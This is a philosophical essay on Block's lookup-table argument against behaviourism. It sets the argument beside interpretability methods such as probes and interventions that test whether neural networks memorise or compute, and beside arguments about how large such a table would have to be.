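# Block's lookup-table argument and what is found inside neural networks

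## Lookup tables, heuristics and algorithms, and how researchers look for them inside a neural network

One system can look up stored answers to questions, while another gives the same answers by working them out. Philosophers of mind have disputed for decades whether this difference bears on a system's intelligence. The dispute now has an empirical side because of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognisers. A network learns from examples, and its answers alone often don't show whether it has stored those examples or learned how to work the answers out.

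The usual example of a lookup table is an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The machine stores every sensible conversation a person could type within an hour, and it picks each reply by finding a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one. Block argued that the machine, which later writers nicknamed Blockhead, would converse as sensibly as a person but have no intelligence at all.

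Whether the difference matters depends on which of three questions one is asking, and people often confuse them. The first is whether a system is intelligent, which for Block means "something like the possession of thought or reason", not a ranking of people. The second is whether it understands a given subject. An intelligent being can lack such understanding. Block mentions someone who knows only English and memorises replies in Chinese, and this person certainly thinks but does not understand Chinese. The third is whether the system is conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all. Evidence about how a system processes information may have no bearing on this last question, since the inner representations that cognitive scientists posit, even in people, need not be conscious.

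Most experiments on neural networks study one narrow subject, such as addition or a board game. Their results therefore bear first on whether a network understands that subject, and conclusions about its intelligence require further argument.

### Three ways to add two numbers

Take all the sums of two numbers between 00 and 99. There are 100 choices for each number, so there are 10,000 sums.

A lookup table is a store of input-output pairs from which a system retrieves an answer without working it out. For this task, the table has 10,000 lines, one of which is "36 + 59 = 95". A table can't supply an answer for an input that isn't listed. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer to 13 × 12.

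A heuristic is a rule that gives right or nearly right answers on a limited range of inputs. For example, if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, their sum ends in 5. This holds for numbers of any length, but it applies to only one pair of endings and settles only one digit. A hundred such rules cover every pair of endings. Other rules can narrow down the size of the sum. For instance, a number from 35 to 39 plus a number from 55 to 59 is between 90 and 98. Dividing the range from 0 to 99 into twenty bands of five gives 400 rules of this sort, each of which narrows the sum to nine consecutive numbers. Nine consecutive numbers all have different last digits, so the ending and the size together leave exactly one candidate. For 36 + 59, that is 95, the only number from 90 to 98 that ends in 5. These 500 rules correctly give all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and none of them involves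 carrying.

A general algorithm is one procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, including inputs it has never been used on. Column addition is a familiar example. To add 36 and 59, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which gives 95.

All three give the same answers on two-digit sums, but they differ on 136 + 259. The table has no entry for this sum. The rule about endings still gives a final 5, but no size rule has a range that includes 136, so the other digits are undetermined. If the size rules read only the last two digits, the answer would be 95. Column addition continues to a third column and gives 395.

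These distinctions are less clear in real cases. Column addition includes a small table, because anyone who adds this way remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 rather than working it out. So a system can use an algorithm for long sums and a table for single digits. Whether a rule counts as "limited" also depends on the range of cases considered. Yetman imagines a driver who reaches her children's school from any point in her city by taking every right turn. The rule always works in that city if no roads are closed, but it would be useless in another.

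For any finite set of questions with definite answers, one can write a table that lists every question with its answer. Passing a finite test therefore never strictly rules out a lookup table, although a table may be a wildly implausible explanation of the result.

### What training does to a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the outcome to the next layer. The numbers that flow through the units on a particular input are the network's activity, which researchers usually call "activations". After training, the weights normally stay the same, while the activity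 changes with each input.

Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. It starts with weights that do the task badly, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this over millions or billions of examples produces a network that does the task well. The error depends only on the outputs, not on how the network produces them, which is why researchers ask whether a network uses tables or algorithms.

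A language model is a neural network trained to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. To write, the model adds a likely token to the text, takes the longer text as its new input, and repeats. To turn the model into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to conclude that such a system cannot reason because it "only predicts the next word", since the task used to train a system does not fully describe what the system learned to do.

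To check whether a network has done more than store its examples, researchers keep some examples out of training and test the network on those. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using sentences that made heavy use of "every", "some", "no" and "not". Both networks scored above 99% on the training examples. On the held-out examples, the network that started from a language model called BERT scored 88.50%, while an older design that started from random weights scored 46.32%. Most of what the second network had learned did not carry over to new examples, which raises the suspicion that it had memorised the training examples.

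A good held-out score rules out a bare lookup table, but not a set of heuristics. Suppose a network trains on a random half of the 10,000 sums. A bare table of that half would fail on the other half. But half the sums are plenty for learning all 500 rules about endings and sizes, and a network that had learned those rules would score as well as one that had learned to carry. Telling these two networks apart requires inputs that differ in kind from the training data (out-of-distribution inputs), such as sums of three-digit numbers.

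Linguists build tests on the same principle. A model that makes each verb agree with the nearest noun will do well on ordinary English, where the nearest noun is usually the subject. But after "The keys to the cabinet", it will wrongly prefer "is" to "are". Millière and Buckner report that modern language models handle many such sentences correctly, which is evidence against this heuristic but doesn't rule out subtler ones.

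### Why "lookup" in a network is not a list

A trained network contains only weights, not a list of answers, and it produces every answer, memorised or not, through the same multiplications and additions. In that minimal sense, a network always computes. When people say that it looks an answer up, they mean that its weights hold something specific to one training example, and that the answer doesn't come from a rule that covers similar examples.

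The items stored in a network also share storage. A single weight typically helps produce many different answers, whereas each line of a printed table holds one sum and can be struck out without losing the others. Researchers have found that networks can represent more items than they have units by giving each item a pattern of activity across many units and letting the patterns overlap. They call this superposition, and Yetman notes evidence that individual training examples, as well as general features, can overlap in this way.

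The closest thing to a table inside a language model may be its feed-forward layers, which process each token's activity separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a proposal that these layers act as memories made of keys and values. Each key is a pattern in the incoming activity. When that pattern occurs, the layer adds an associated value that pushes the output towards certain words. This is a kind of retrieval, but many keys can match at once, and the same information is often stored in several places.

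For these reasons, no current language model is literally Block's machine. Millière and Buckner add two more reasons: language models produce text that occurs nowhere in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount, although they do reproduce some passages word for word.

Some sceptics have moved to a looser idea, approximate retrieval. Yetman illustrates it with a translator that sorts English words into buckets by the letter pairs in them. The translator has no stored translation for "kitty", but the word shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so it goes into the same bucket and is translated as *chaton*. Yetman replies that the buckets are themselves learned representations of features of the input, so the sceptic has described one way of using representations rather than an alternative to them. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also means that a sufficiently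 approximate table is hard to distinguish from a collection of heuristics.

### Probes and interventions

Different methods can produce the same answers, so researchers look inside a neural network to find out which method it uses. In mechanistic interpretability, they use the network's weights and activity to work out what computation it carries out. They often also try to find the circuit, the part of the network that causes its behaviour on a given task. Two basic tools are the probe and the intervention.

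A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activity. For example, to test whether the first layer of a translation network carries information about the input's language, they record that layer's activity on many sentences, label each recording "English" or "French", and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the layer carries that information. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one might work out the answer itself, and they might then wrongly credit the network.

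A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Its middle layer has three units. The first holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the last number alone. Given 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3. The output copies the second unit and gives the others a weight of zero. A probe can read the partial sum perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

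The same problem arises when researchers study how a network computes 36 + 59. The digits determine whether the sum needs a carry, so a probe may well read "carry" from any activity that still encodes the digits, even if the network uses stored sums or rules about the numbers' last digits and sizes.

Probes can also detect the wrong property. In a case Yetman discusses, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activity. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy collapsed on negated versions of them, in some cases to below chance. They had presumably detected something that only correlated with truth in the original set.

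In an intervention, researchers change or remove some of the network's activity and check what happens to the output. In one form, called a swap, they run a network that adds three numbers on 1, 2 and 3, and replace the activity that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers with the activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 4 + 5 to its own 3 and outputs 12. In the tiny network above, a swap on the first unit leaves the answer at 6, which shows that the network doesn't use that unit to compute its answer, a fact the probe missed.

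For the two-digit sum, a researcher could copy the supposed carry signal from a run on 31 + 52, which needs no carry, into a run on 36 + 59. If the network adds in columns and this signal is its carry, the answer should drop from 95 to 85.

Interventions have worked on language as well as on toy arithmetic. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a language model's activity, the model got worse at subject-verb agreement. In the 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner take this as strong evidence that the model uses that information.

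Probing a network's activity and swapping it can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the activity that correspond to the objects changed the answer, though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but swapping them no longer changed the answer.

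Interventions can mislead too. Changing a component may have no effect on the output because the network has a second route to the same answer. A component's measured effect also depends on what the other components are doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed in a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2 that this dependence can completely hide an important component or exaggerate the effect of a minor one.

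A positive result can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network into internal states it would not reach by itself. This is often harmless, but sometimes the artificial state activates a pathway that is dormant in normal use, and the experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism the network does not ordinarily rely on. Researchers disagree about how common these pathways are in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

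Even a sound intervention may show only where something happens. Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong causal effect may be a small part of the mechanism, and that locating it does not reveal how the network does the computation. A researcher who has found the units that "95" depends on still has to find out whether they store that sum, apply a rule about endings, or pass along a carry.

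## Block's argument that intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced

Block wrote his paper against behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves or would behave. He thought philosophers had already refuted behaviourism about belief, desire and pain, but that a behaviourist account of intelligence could survive their arguments. So he made this account as strong as he could before attacking it.

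### Repairing the Turing test

Block starts with the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The crudest behaviourist definition equates intelligence with passing. This makes the test infallible by definition, so it would make no sense to ask whether an intelligent machine had failed for some irrelevant reason. A better definition equates intelligence with a disposition to pass, which a system can have even if it fails a particular test.

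The judge is also unreliable. Some judges would identify an intelligent machine as a machine from its "machinish" style, while others are too easy to fool. Block describes a two-hundred-line program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranks "father" above "everybody", so if you type "My father is afraid of everybody", it responds with a question about what else comes to mind when you think of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

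Block therefore drops the judge and requires only that the replies be sensible. He doubts that anyone can define "sensible" without already relying on the idea of intelligence, but he grants it to the behaviourist for the sake of argument. (In a later text, which students read in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he treats this as an objection in its own right, because it defines one mental notion by another.)

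The last revision replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because a paralysed person, or a clever one playing dumb, has the capacity without the disposition. The final definition equates intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

This version escapes the usual objections to behaviourism. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and one can also imagine people who feel no pain but fake it perfectly. Pain behaviour is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for pain. But anyone who could fake intelligence perfectly, whatever the questions, would seem to have to be intelligent. Block needed an example of something that could fake it without having any intelligence.

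### The machine

The builders of Block's machine start with every string of sentences that someone could type within an hour. This set is finite because only finitely many strings of letters are that long. The builders keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. If the judge goes first and the parties take turns, one sentence each, the sensible replies are the even-numbered sentences. Block uses "sensible" loosely, so nonsense is a sensible reply if the judge opens with "Let's see you talk nonsense". To make the replies convincing, the builders might give the machine a single personality, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha's.

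Suppose the judge types "Do you like gardening?" The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, say "Yes, I grow roses." The judge types "Are they hard to look after?" The machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences in that order, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

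A second version stores the conversations as a tree, which avoids repeating their shared beginnings. The programmers write a single reply to each remark the judge could open with. Below that reply is a branch for each thing the judge could type next, again with a single reply, and so on. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist McDermott (2013) points out that the judge's remarks alone then determine what the machine types. He adds that the table must store pauses, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and answering both at the same speed would reveal the machine.

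Block explained in an online forum, where he posted as NedBlock (2010), that the programmers cover every input "by exhaustion", so they don't have to foresee what a judge might think of. The possible sequences of letters include one that describes a laser and another that describes a similar device that breaks the laws of physics. The programmers only have to write what an intelligent person would reply to each.

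### From the machine to psychologism

The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, as the repaired definition requires, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, that capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.

Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Two systems could be alike in everything they do, would do and could do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently. Block admits that his example falls slightly short of showing this, because his machine replies as some sensible person might, while psychologism requires a perfect match with an intelligent being. He therefore supposes that the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to decide exactly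 what she would say.

Block also extends the example beyond typing. He imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series can occur in a given time, and nobody would take that as a reason to deny that the Martians were intelligent. Programmers could in principle list every series of sensory inputs and pair each one with a movement. The resulting robot would act as a person would in every situation, but only by looking up its movements in the list.

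The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the machine has no intelligence. McDermott remarks that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees with its conclusion, but their agreement is not a reason to accept it. Block's reason is that the machine does very little to produce a reply. It matches one string of letters against others and copies out the next sentence. Block answers the charge that he is just redefining "intelligent" by saying that our ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances. Something can meet all the usual criteria for gold and turn out not to be gold, and intelligence may work the same way.

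Block isn't sure what he would say if people turned out to process information as his machine does. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can concede that God would then exist and still remain an atheist. To the objection that nobody could build so large a machine, Block replies that he claims only that it is logically possible.

### What Block leaves open

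Block uses another story about Martians to show that psychologism isn't a prejudice in favour of human brains. People meet Martians who behave just as humans do, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Psychologists from both planets then find that the mechanisms underlying human and Martian behaviour are very different. A human might reason directly with English sentences, for example, while a Martian first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logical form explicit. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. Psychologism can allow any number of ways of producing behaviour, as long as it rules out at least one.

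Block thinks the table lacks a kind of "richness" of information processing that Martians and humans share. He suggests that this richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but says he can't explain it further. He doesn't think he needs to, since one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if one had no better definition. He also doubts that all the unintelligent systems able to pass the test share a kind of processing, because he suspects that a computer simulating a person particle by particle would be unintelligent too.

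This defence is fair, but it limits what the argument can do. We can judge a bare lookup table unintelligent without knowing what makes processing rich, because the table does almost no processing. A neural network does a great deal, and Block's paper does not explain how to tell whether it is the right sort. Later writers have tried to supply a criterion. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), for instance, proposes a numerical measure on which a large lookup table scores close to zero.

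### Whose intelligence the machine displays

Block says that all the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block doesn't think the same is true of every machine that people design. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's is, even though the person's parents did a lot to produce it.

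Block makes the point with a chess story that a colleague told him was true. Another Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He waits for the first grandmaster's move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. In effect the grandmasters are playing each other, and Jones is certain to get half the points. Anyone watching a single board would think he was brilliant, but he found the method in a comic book. Block concludes that a performance is misleading evidence of the performer's intelligence to the degree that it merely echoes someone else's.

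Block says in a note that the machine's lack of intelligence doesn't depend on other people having written its lines. Exactly the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". The programmers' role explains why the machine seems intelligent, but not why it is unintelligent.

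In forum comments from 2010, Block describes the use of live, intelligent people to store the replies as the whole idea of the machine. This may seem to conflict with his argument, but the two are consistent if the people are there to make it believable that every reply is sensible.

McDermott thinks the programmers distort the thought experiment. He argues that if people act out every possible conversation to write the table, the table is essentially a recording of their mental states. He asks us to suppose instead that cognitive science one day produces a computational model of a mind. Software could then transform the model into a table without anyone composing replies. The table would be an optimised version of the model, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too. He concludes that we can't dismiss out of hand the possibility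 that the table is intelligent.

The step from the model to the table is doubtful. The transformation guarantees the same answers, but McDermott can't assume that the same answers guarantee the same mental states, because that is what Block and the behaviourist disagree about. He does show that some of the scorn people feel for the machine may come from picturing its authors, and Block's own note gives people reason to discount that part of it.

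A language model falls between the table that people wrote and the one that arose by accident. Its training text comes mostly from people who were thinking about what they wrote, but they weren't writing replies for the model, and an automatic procedure set its weights. According to Block's note, where a system's contents came from doesn't settle whether the system is intelligent. If borrowed material were enough to rule out intelligence, no language model could be intelligent, and neither could most people, who get their language and many of their opinions from others.

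The source of the contents still matters as evidence. If a model reproduces a joke from its training data, the joke shows the wit of whoever wrote it, much as Jones's moves show the skill of the grandmasters. If the joke is new, no earlier author wrote all of it, and one has to ask how the network produced it. In their 2024 introduction, Millière and Buckner compare reproducing training data to a student finding a test's answer key online and copying it. Researchers also worry about this problem, which they call data contamination when a test's questions were already in the model's training data.

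### Whether the fault lies in the behaviour

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but disagrees about why. He attributes the lack to the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes, so he thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein for the idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. He also compares the machine's answers to a poetic dialogue in which one man whispers the words.

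Whether the objection works depends on what "linguistic behaviour" includes. If it means only the words on the screen, it is hard to see what the fault could be, since Block stipulated that all the machine's replies are sensible, including those it would have given to other remarks. The machine has nothing to type once the hour is over, but Block notes that people have limits too. Few could keep up a Turing test for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred, and the programmers could make a table that lasts as long as a human life. A typing machine also can't pass the salt, as a person who understands the word "salt" can, but Block's robot could.

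"Behaviour" might instead mean acts such as asserting, promising or joking, rather than just producing the right words. In this sense, a man who repeats whispered words of love is not declaring his own love, and perhaps Block's machine never really answers anyone. But one can't tell a declaration from a repetition without knowing where the words came from. The text in the edX course makes a similar point about throwing, since the same movements might be a dance to get the ants off if they had a different mental cause. If a description of behaviour already includes its cause, Ben-Yami's position comes close to Block's, and much of the dispute is about the word "behaviour".

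Ben-Yami's supporters could still insist that the cause that matters lies outside the machine, with the people who composed its lines, which would make its inner processing irrelevant. The cosmic accident counts against this, because nobody composed that machine's lines. If it is unintelligent too, borrowed lines can't be the explanation, and its processing is the obvious candidate. A behaviourist might reply that accidental strings are meaningless marks, so this machine isn't using language at all. That could be right, but defending it would require a theory of meaning that separates the machine's words from a person's and isn't based on anything that happens inside either.

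### Judging GPT-4 by its behaviour

Block's argument became more pressing once chatbots could hold a conversation. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, passed for human at least 30% of the time in a two-person version of the Turing test. In the same year, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, medicine, law and psychology. They based their tests on psychological research into intelligence and asked for unusual combinations of skills, which made it less likely that the model was reciting. They concluded that one could reasonably see GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence.

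*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) gives two reasons not to infer intelligence from behaviour alone. When a child passes a psychological test, or a crow bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle, we also know from evolutionary biology and studies of the brain that children and crows resemble adult humans in relevant ways. It is therefore reasonable to explain their similar behaviour by similar processes. We have no comparable evidence for language models, and they have also learned from an enormous amount of internet text. A test that is good enough for children may therefore not be good enough for GPT-4.

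His other reason is that mimicry is possible. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic and would tap his hoof fourteen times when someone asked for 7 × 2. Investigators found that he succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was reading the questioner's unintentional cues. Better tests of behaviour were enough to expose this, but Block's machine is designed so that no such test within its time limit could expose it.

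Grzankowski accepts that GPT-4, unlike Block's machine, seems able to go off script, but he thinks a mimic can also fail by lacking sensitivity to meaning. He borrows an example from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both of them itself. The octopus follows no script, yet it doesn't seem to know English. Grzankowski thinks it lacks sensitivity to meaning because nothing it does with the signals depends on what they mean.

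Grzankowski explains this sensitivity using the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of representation. Suppose one of an animal's brain states reliably occurs when ripe fruit hangs overhead, and because of this correlation, learning gives the state the function of making the animal reach up. On Dretske's account, the state then represents the fruit, and the animal reaches partly because of what the state represents. Grzankowski thinks that training could produce such states in a network, and that researchers have to look inside to find out whether it has.

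One of Grzankowski's examples is a study by Wang and colleagues of GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model. The model has to finish sentences that stop just before a name. In one, John and Mary go to the shops, John then gives some milk to somebody, and the model supplies "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit that in effect finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. Grzankowski argues that this isn't competence with the verb "to give". A competent speaker might use the facts that John is doing the giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves. He is more hopeful about a network that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello and seems to keep track of the board.

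Grzankowski's verdict on GPT-2 Small is persuasive as it applies to giving. But the circuit isn't a lookup table, since the same three steps work for names in general. They fail only when the sentence changes in certain ways, for instance when Sue also goes to the shops and two names are left over. Grzankowski needs a standard for telling better processes from worse ones, but he says he can't offer necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence. He got much better evidence from looking inside the model than he would have from a conversation with it, but he still lacks an account of what richness is.

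Millière and Buckner make more practical use of Block's machine. They propose to treat "it is only a Blockhead" as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that researchers keep until evidence refutes it. Psychologists who study animals have worked this way for more than a century, under a rule known as Morgan's Canon. They first try to explain a clever performance by a reflex or simple conditioning, and credit the animal with more only if those explanations fail. Millière and Buckner suggest that retrieval from memory should be one of the simple explanations for a language model's performance.

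The hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously because deep networks can store so much. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of millions of examples, even though the labels were random and there was no rule to find. Even so, they expect the hypothesis to fail as a general account of language models, which can combine patterns from their training data into new text.

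The hypothesis is best tested one ability at a time, because the same model can recite one answer and work out the next. Refuting it for a task also doesn't settle whether the model performs that task intelligently. The name-finding circuit in GPT-2 Small refutes the hypothesis for name-finding, but Grzankowski still calls the process dumb.

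## The reply that no table could be large enough

Someone who judges intelligence by behaviour can agree that Block's machine would be unintelligent but not worry about it, because nobody could build it. The number of possible conversations grows so fast with their length that a complete table for even short conversations would be too large to build. A real system that replies sensibly throughout a long conversation on any subject the judge chooses therefore can't be using such a table. It must have a more compact way of producing its replies, which makes passing the test good evidence of intelligence, though not proof.

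Descartes had this thought before computers existed. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls reason a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, whereas a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action. He concludes that no machine could in practice have enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life.

### Counting the conversations

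Block himself supplies figures for this objection. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 (a 1 followed by thirty zeros) grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of these also make sense. An hour's test might take 100 sentences. With 10^15 choices for each, there are 10^1500 possible strings, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

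Block's tree version needs far fewer entries, because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, only those 50 create branches, and the tree has 10^750 paths, which is still far too many to store. Block also suggests holding the test in Basic English, which has 850 words, but a small vocabulary doesn't help much. Even if the judge had only a hundred possible remarks at each turn, fifty turns would give 10^100 paths.

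McDermott instead counts what the judge could type. If the judge can type 500 characters at a time, there are more than 10^988 possible inputs, nearly all gibberish. He therefore limits the judge to the 10,000 most common words, plus a few invented words and some punctuation, which leaves about 3.3 × 10^367 branches at a single point in the tree. For comparison, he divides the observable universe into cubes one Planck length across, a distance far smaller than any particle, and gets about 2 × 10^185 cubes. For a test with fifty exchanges, he estimates that the whole tree has about 10^17,500 points. His own figures multiply out to more than 10^18,000, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

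These totals differ so much because they rest on different guesses about what a judge might type. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson focuses instead on the rate of growth. Each extra remark multiplies the size of the table, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The resources an efficient program needs grow much more slowly, for instance in proportion to that length. Aaronson points out that for a test of any fixed length, a table that passes it exists as a mathematical object. Some program could therefore pass, and the question is whether one could do so using a feasible amount of memory and time.

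### How long a test a table could pass

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks how long a test a table could pass if only the laws of physics limited its size.

He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so saying a word is like choosing from 2^5, or 32, equally likely candidates. At this rate, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles nearly seventeen times every second.

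Shieber assumes that the table can fill the universe and store one bit in every cube one Planck length across, which he calls a gross overestimate. This gives roughly 2^610 bits. Even if each conversation takes up only one bit, the table cannot cover conversations longer than 610 bits, or 36.6 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider on his estimate, the table could cover conversations only 0.6 seconds longer.

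A store that size would also be useless, because a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. If light from every entry must reach the judge before the test ends, the limit falls to 27.1 seconds, and the size of the universe no longer matters. Physicists working on quantum gravity have argued that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. That would reduce the limit to about 18 seconds. A ball with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit (10^12 bits) in each cubic centimetre, could hold enough entries for a test of 5.6 seconds.

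The exact number of seconds depends on Shieber's assumptions about language. Block's test is slower, because people type it, and his 10^15 sentences come to only about 2.5 bits a word. On Block's figures, the universe-sized store could hold every string of twelve sentences, or about seven minutes of his hour, ignoring signal delays. The tree version would last twice as long. Either would outlast the five minutes of questioning in Turing's prediction about the test, so Shieber's title is a little too strong. He is clearly right, though, about anything people might build. The mile-radius ball holds about 1.7 × 10^28 bits, too few even for the 10^30 strings of two sentences that Block's figures imply.

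A builder might save space by storing only a small share of the conversations and hoping the judge stays within it. A sampling argument in Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) counts against this. If a system can handle fewer than half of all possible inputs, the chance that it handles more than three quarters of k randomly chosen inputs is less than e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

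Shieber borrows this idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a questioner checks a claim by asking random questions. She accepts a small risk of error, which she can calculate and reduce by asking more. Shieber concludes only that Block's machine is no longer a reason to deny that passing the Turing test could prove intelligence. But the calculation assumes random inputs, and judges don't pick their remarks at random from everything they could type.

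### Adding long lists of numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) moves the argument to arithmetic because it is hard to say exactly what counts as a sensible conversation. He is responding to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined following a book of instructions for answering messages in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. Searle claimed that he could memorise the book and still not understand a word of Chinese. Levesque objects that this depends on what is in the book, which Searle doesn't specify.

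Levesque imagines a person who can't add, in a room with a book called Book A. Visitors hand in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, the section given by the second, and so on, and copies out the number printed at the end. That number is always the right sum, but the person isn't adding, just as someone who phones a friend for the answer isn't adding.

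The list of numbers fits on one page, but Book A would need 10^200 entries. Levesque thought in 2009 that about 10^20 entries was the most anyone could store, which is only enough for the sums of two ten-digit numbers. A version of Book A with only 10^20 of its entries would be useless, since the chance that it contained a random list of twenty numbers would be 1 in 10^180.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a table of the hundred sums of two single digits and instructions for column addition. Levesque says that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know what the marks are for.

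*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion because there are infinitely many sums, which no finite book could list. Block can easily answer that version, because there are only finitely many sums a judge could type in an hour. Levesque's version is harder to answer, because it needs nothing longer than a page.

Levesque still agrees with Block on an important point, that whether someone is adding depends on how they get the answers. He accepts that a person with Book A would produce all the right sums without adding. But he denies that Book A shows anyone could really do this, because he thinks "possible in principle" is an empty phrase for a book that can't exist. He also recognizes that ruling out Book A doesn't rule out every other way of getting the sums without adding.

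### Dennett's amendment and Block's replies

Block's main answer to these calculations is that his machine only needs to be logically possible. The behaviourists he was arguing against offered an account of what intelligence is, and such an account has to hold in every conceivable case. One conceivable machine that satisfies the account but has no intelligence refutes it, however large the machine is.

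A behaviourist might instead say that the link between intelligence and sensible replies is a law of psychology, not a definition. Block thinks the machine refutes this too. Physics determines how much information fits into a given space. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, physics would be different but human psychology might be the same. Likewise, people with our psychology could live in a world where matter is infinitely divisible and the whole table fits into a head-sized object. He adds that physicists haven't ruled out such matter even in our universe. Shieber's lower limits, which draw on later work in physics, make that last suggestion look much weaker, but they don't affect the rest of the argument.

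The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave Block a different reply at a conference in 1978. Researchers in artificial intelligence already held that an intelligent system must keep its search for answers from growing exponentially. Dennett proposed adding this requirement to the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. Block's machine would then not count as intelligent.

Block answers that anyone who accepts this amendment has accepted his view, psychologism, because the amendment places a condition, however mild, on the processing inside the system. This reply seems decisive against anyone who wants to define intelligence by behaviour alone.

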